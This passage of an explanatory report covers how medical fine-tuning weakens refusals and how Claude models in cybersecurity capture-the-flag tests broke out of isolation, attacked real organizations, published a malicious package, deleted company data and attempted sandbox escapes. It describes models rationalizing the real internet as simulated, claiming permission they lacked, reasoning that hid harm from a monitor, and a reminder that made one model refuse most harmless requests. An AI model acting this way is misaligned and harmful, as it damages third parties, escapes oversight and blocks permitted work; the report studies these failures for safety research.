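| OpenBioLLM | Llama 3 | higher |
| Aloe | Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 | higher |
| MedGemma 4B | Gemma 3 | higher |
| MedGemma 27B | Gemma 3 | lower |

With only 14 pairs, the overall result doesn't establish that medical training is harmless. Many of the general models also had little safety to lose. All 17 Llama models in the study had violation rates above 60%.

Nakao and Takemoto suggest that training on clinical questions rewards a model for following instructions, which can weaken its refusals. That fits the controlled experiments in which medical texts made two small models refuse less, but it doesn't explain why UltraMedical improved. UltraMedical, Meditron3 and Aloe are all versions of Llama 3.1 with added medical training, but they didn't all change in the same direction, so something other than the presence of medical knowledge must have made the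 difference.

The results have many possible explanations. The teams chose different texts, answer styles and training methods, and some may have included examples of refusing. They may also have started from different versions of the same model, since companies often release one version with chat and safety training and another without. The study didn't measure how much each model had improved at medicine, so nobody can compare the pairs at equal gains. It also switched off extended reasoning wherever possible, so there is no reasoning gain to compare with the medical one. Finally, a robot doesn't need medical knowledge to ignore an alarm, so a model that had become more useful for specifically medical harm could have scored the same as before.

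A reminder to behave responsibly helped less here than it had with search agents, where it restored about half of the lost refusals. Among the 17 models with the highest violation rates, it lowered the average rate only from 90.1% to 84.6%. With the reminder, MedGemma 4B refused 96.3% of a matching set of harmless instructions, up from 7.0% without it, but still violated the principles on more than 70% of the harmful ones.

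Across the 72 models in the study, newer models tended to be safer, and among the open models, larger ones did too. That counts against the idea that capability generally grows faster than safety, at least for plain harmful instructions. But developers improved their safety training over the same period, so greater capability may not be what made the models safer.

### Real intrusions during security tests

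In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched its own records, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* described three cases in which Claude models had entered real organizations' systems. In September, Anthropic added a fourth case and published an assessment of why the models had acted as they did.

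All four cases happened in "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model gets a fictional scenario and has to find a secret on a target computer. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake gave them access. None of the prompts specified which systems the models could attack. The models ran without the filters that normally block help with cyberattacks.

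Four models were involved: Claude Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.7, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and an unreleased research model. Each run lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours. Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository, and Opus 4.7 copied and deleted a real company's data. Two of the organizations Anthropic reached hadn't noticed anything, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

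Anthropic at first attributed the incidents mainly to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning often described the internet as a simulation. By September, it no longer accepted that reasoning at face value and had identified two problems: *biased reasoning*, or interpreting evidence selectively in ways that justify what the model is already doing, and *recklessness*, or continuing to pursue a task even when this could cause harm.

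The evidence of bias is strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic showed each tool result from the incident to a separate copy of the model, and the copies judged that 79% came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly treated new evidence as a sign of the real internet in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. When security companies' scanners installed its package, the model took them for scripted actors in the exercise. The research model showed a smaller gap, with 66% judged real out of context and 31% while it was actively testing whether the internet was real.

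The prompt, rather than bias, may explain part of the gap. It falsely ruled out internet access, and the copies hadn't read it. A careful reasoner who trusted it would also lean towards "simulated". However, the prompt can't easily explain how the model's answers changed over time. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked whether the model's actions might affect real systems. Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to its plan, up to 88% of its answers acknowledged this possibility. Roughly 200 actions later, about 15% did, although the model had seen more signs of a real internet by then.

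### What made the harm possible and what decided the conduct

The models could do harm only because they had the technical skill to enter the systems and an open connection to reach them. But a model with both can still stop, as the research model did when it recognized the name of a real company. One interpretation is therefore that poor reasoning about the evidence decided how the models behaved. On this view, Mythos 5 had the information it needed but failed to use it, much like the students who remembered the fortress story but didn't apply it to the tumour.

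Anthropic tested such explanations by editing the transcripts and letting the models continue from chosen points. The table shows how often the models kept engaging with the outside systems or carrying out their plans.

| Model | What the researchers added | Continued without it | Continued with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Stronger signs that the system was real | about 45% | about 45% |
| Research model | A statement in its own reasoning that the system was real | 94.5% | 0% |
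| Opus 4.7 | A record showing a long-established business | 69% | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A banner forbidding access | 69% | 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | An operator's note forbidding access | 69% | 0% |

The research model fits the interpretation best, because changing its conclusion changed its conduct. Mythos 5 fits less well, because it went ahead just as often after the added signs raised the share of continuations in which it said the target might be real, from about 11% to 88%. Its written reasoning may have justified a decision that something else had already determined. Only a plain statement that the system was live on the public internet stopped it from using its original route, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of continuations.

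Opus 4.7, by contrast, knew that the company was real but assumed that the exercise covered it. When asked whether it had permission, it said yes 75% of the time, but when asked who had granted that permission, it admitted every time that it had none. This is also poor reasoning, but about authorization, so more evidence that the target was real wouldn't have corrected it.

Another explanation is momentum, meaning that an instruction seems to have less effect as more of the model's own work follows it. When a reminder to stay within the assigned task was the last thing Mythos 5 read, it stopped immediately in 90% of continuations. When three of its own turns followed the reminder, it stopped in only 40%. Newer models with image tools also became safer when researchers repeated the original request just before the final answer.

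The models also lacked a good way to give up. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task eight times, but the command didn't work. When Anthropic gave the research model a permitted way to quit, the model used it every time, within four turns of losing its original target.

These explanations can all be partly right, but a separate incident makes it less likely that false information was the whole cause. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions online during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given it internet access. The evidence comes mostly from one company's study of seven runs. METR, an independent evaluator, has also agreed to investigate the incidents, and Anthropic has given METR's researchers the same access to internal systems as employees, according to Abdullahi (2026),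 in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*.

### Did newer models reason better?

To compare models, Anthropic built 12 simulated scenarios that tempt a model to explain away evidence or rules, and ran each one five times per model. Another model scored this bias from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). Separate simulations measured how often models took severely harmful actions in a capture-the-flag exercise, and how often they tried to escape a *sandbox*, an isolated environment for running software.

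| Model | Average bias score | Runs with severe harm | Runs with a sandbox escape attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | about 4.6 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | about 4.6 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | about 4.0 | 82% | 59% |
| Opus 5 | about 1.7 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | about 1.6 | 33% | 0% |

Bias fell sharply in the two newest models. Mythos 5.1 is the most capable of the five, so a more capable model needn't reason in a more biased way. But the bias scores don't predict severe harm very well, which is further evidence that biased reasoning only partly explains such harm. Opus 4.7 scored slightly worse than Mythos 5 on bias but did severe harm about a quarter as often. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 had much better bias scores than Opus 4.7 but did severe harm more often. Greater skill may be part of the reason, since a more able model can carry out more of the harmful actions it attempts.

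Training choices probably mattered as well. Anthropic had made some exercises that rewarded the model only for accepting that a task was impossible. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with early forms of these exercises and one without, and released the one without because employees found it more usable. The company now calls leaving them out a mistake. In a later experiment, researchers took a copy of Mythos 5 from partway through its RL, when its average bias score was about 5.2, and trained it further with a broader set of these exercises. Its score fell to about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model. The gap suggests that the way a company trains a model to reason can matter as much as the model's reasoning ability.

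### Why the audits gave no warning

The version of Mythos 5 without the exercises had done slightly worse on safety tests before release, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. None of those tests combined the conditions of the incidents. Anthropic had never given a model a security exercise that showed mixed signs of being simulated and real and could not be solved within the permitted systems. It has since added such a test and is adapting its evaluations to include runs of thousands of turns.

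A high rate of harm in the new test may overstate what the model would do to systems it recognized as real, because in every simulated run with severe harm, the model had correctly said that at least part of its surroundings was fake. The real incidents are valuable partly because the model reached the same conclusion in them and was wrong.

These cases also show a limit of reading a model's reasoning. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of the actions in the Mythos 5 transcript, because the model's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%. But the same monitor would probably have missed the research model's intrusion if that model hadn't written down the harm it had noticed. A developer who wants to catch both kinds of failure would have to run the monitor both with and without the reasoning.

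### When developers retest

Developers' rules on retesting mostly concern severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, commits the company to testing models with the best available scaffolds and tailoring the tests to the access users will have. If OpenAI plans to release a model's weights, for example, testing can include fine-tuning the model first. OpenAI treats the results as a lower bound on what the model can do. In May 2026, the company still described this framework as the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026).

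After releasing a model, OpenAI reassesses it if enabling fine-tuning, releasing the weights or adding significant new features means that its earlier reports no longer reasonably apply. But a fine-tuned version of a model below the company's "High" capability threshold ordinarily needs no extra safety measures, unless there is reason to think it has become much more capable. This exemption makes sense for catastrophic misuse, which requires dangerous abilities, but it leaves hospitals less protected, because a medical model can become more willing to follow harmful instructions without approaching that threshold.

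Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, also from May 2026, the company must update its published safety report for a model covered by the EU's AI Act if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting the model's risks no longer holds. Examples include further training that materially changes capabilities, and new uses or integrations that materially increase risk. For its most capable models, OpenAI also decides every six months whether an update is needed. It can skip the update if capabilities haven't materially changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer. Judging whether a change is material may require rerunning some of the tests.

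Anthropic's rules depend more directly on capability. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months. It adds a separate analysis when it releases a model that is significantly more capable than any model whose risks it has already analysed publicly. This capability trigger could miss a change like the one in Mythos 5, where the company left out training exercises that taught the model when to stop.

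These rules don't set different requirements for added knowledge and better reasoning. They also can't be applied to a change that nobody knows about, such as an accidental internet connection. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI began preparing a new version of its framework after one of its unreleased models reached outside systems, and paused its largest planned RL run while it strengthened its safeguards.
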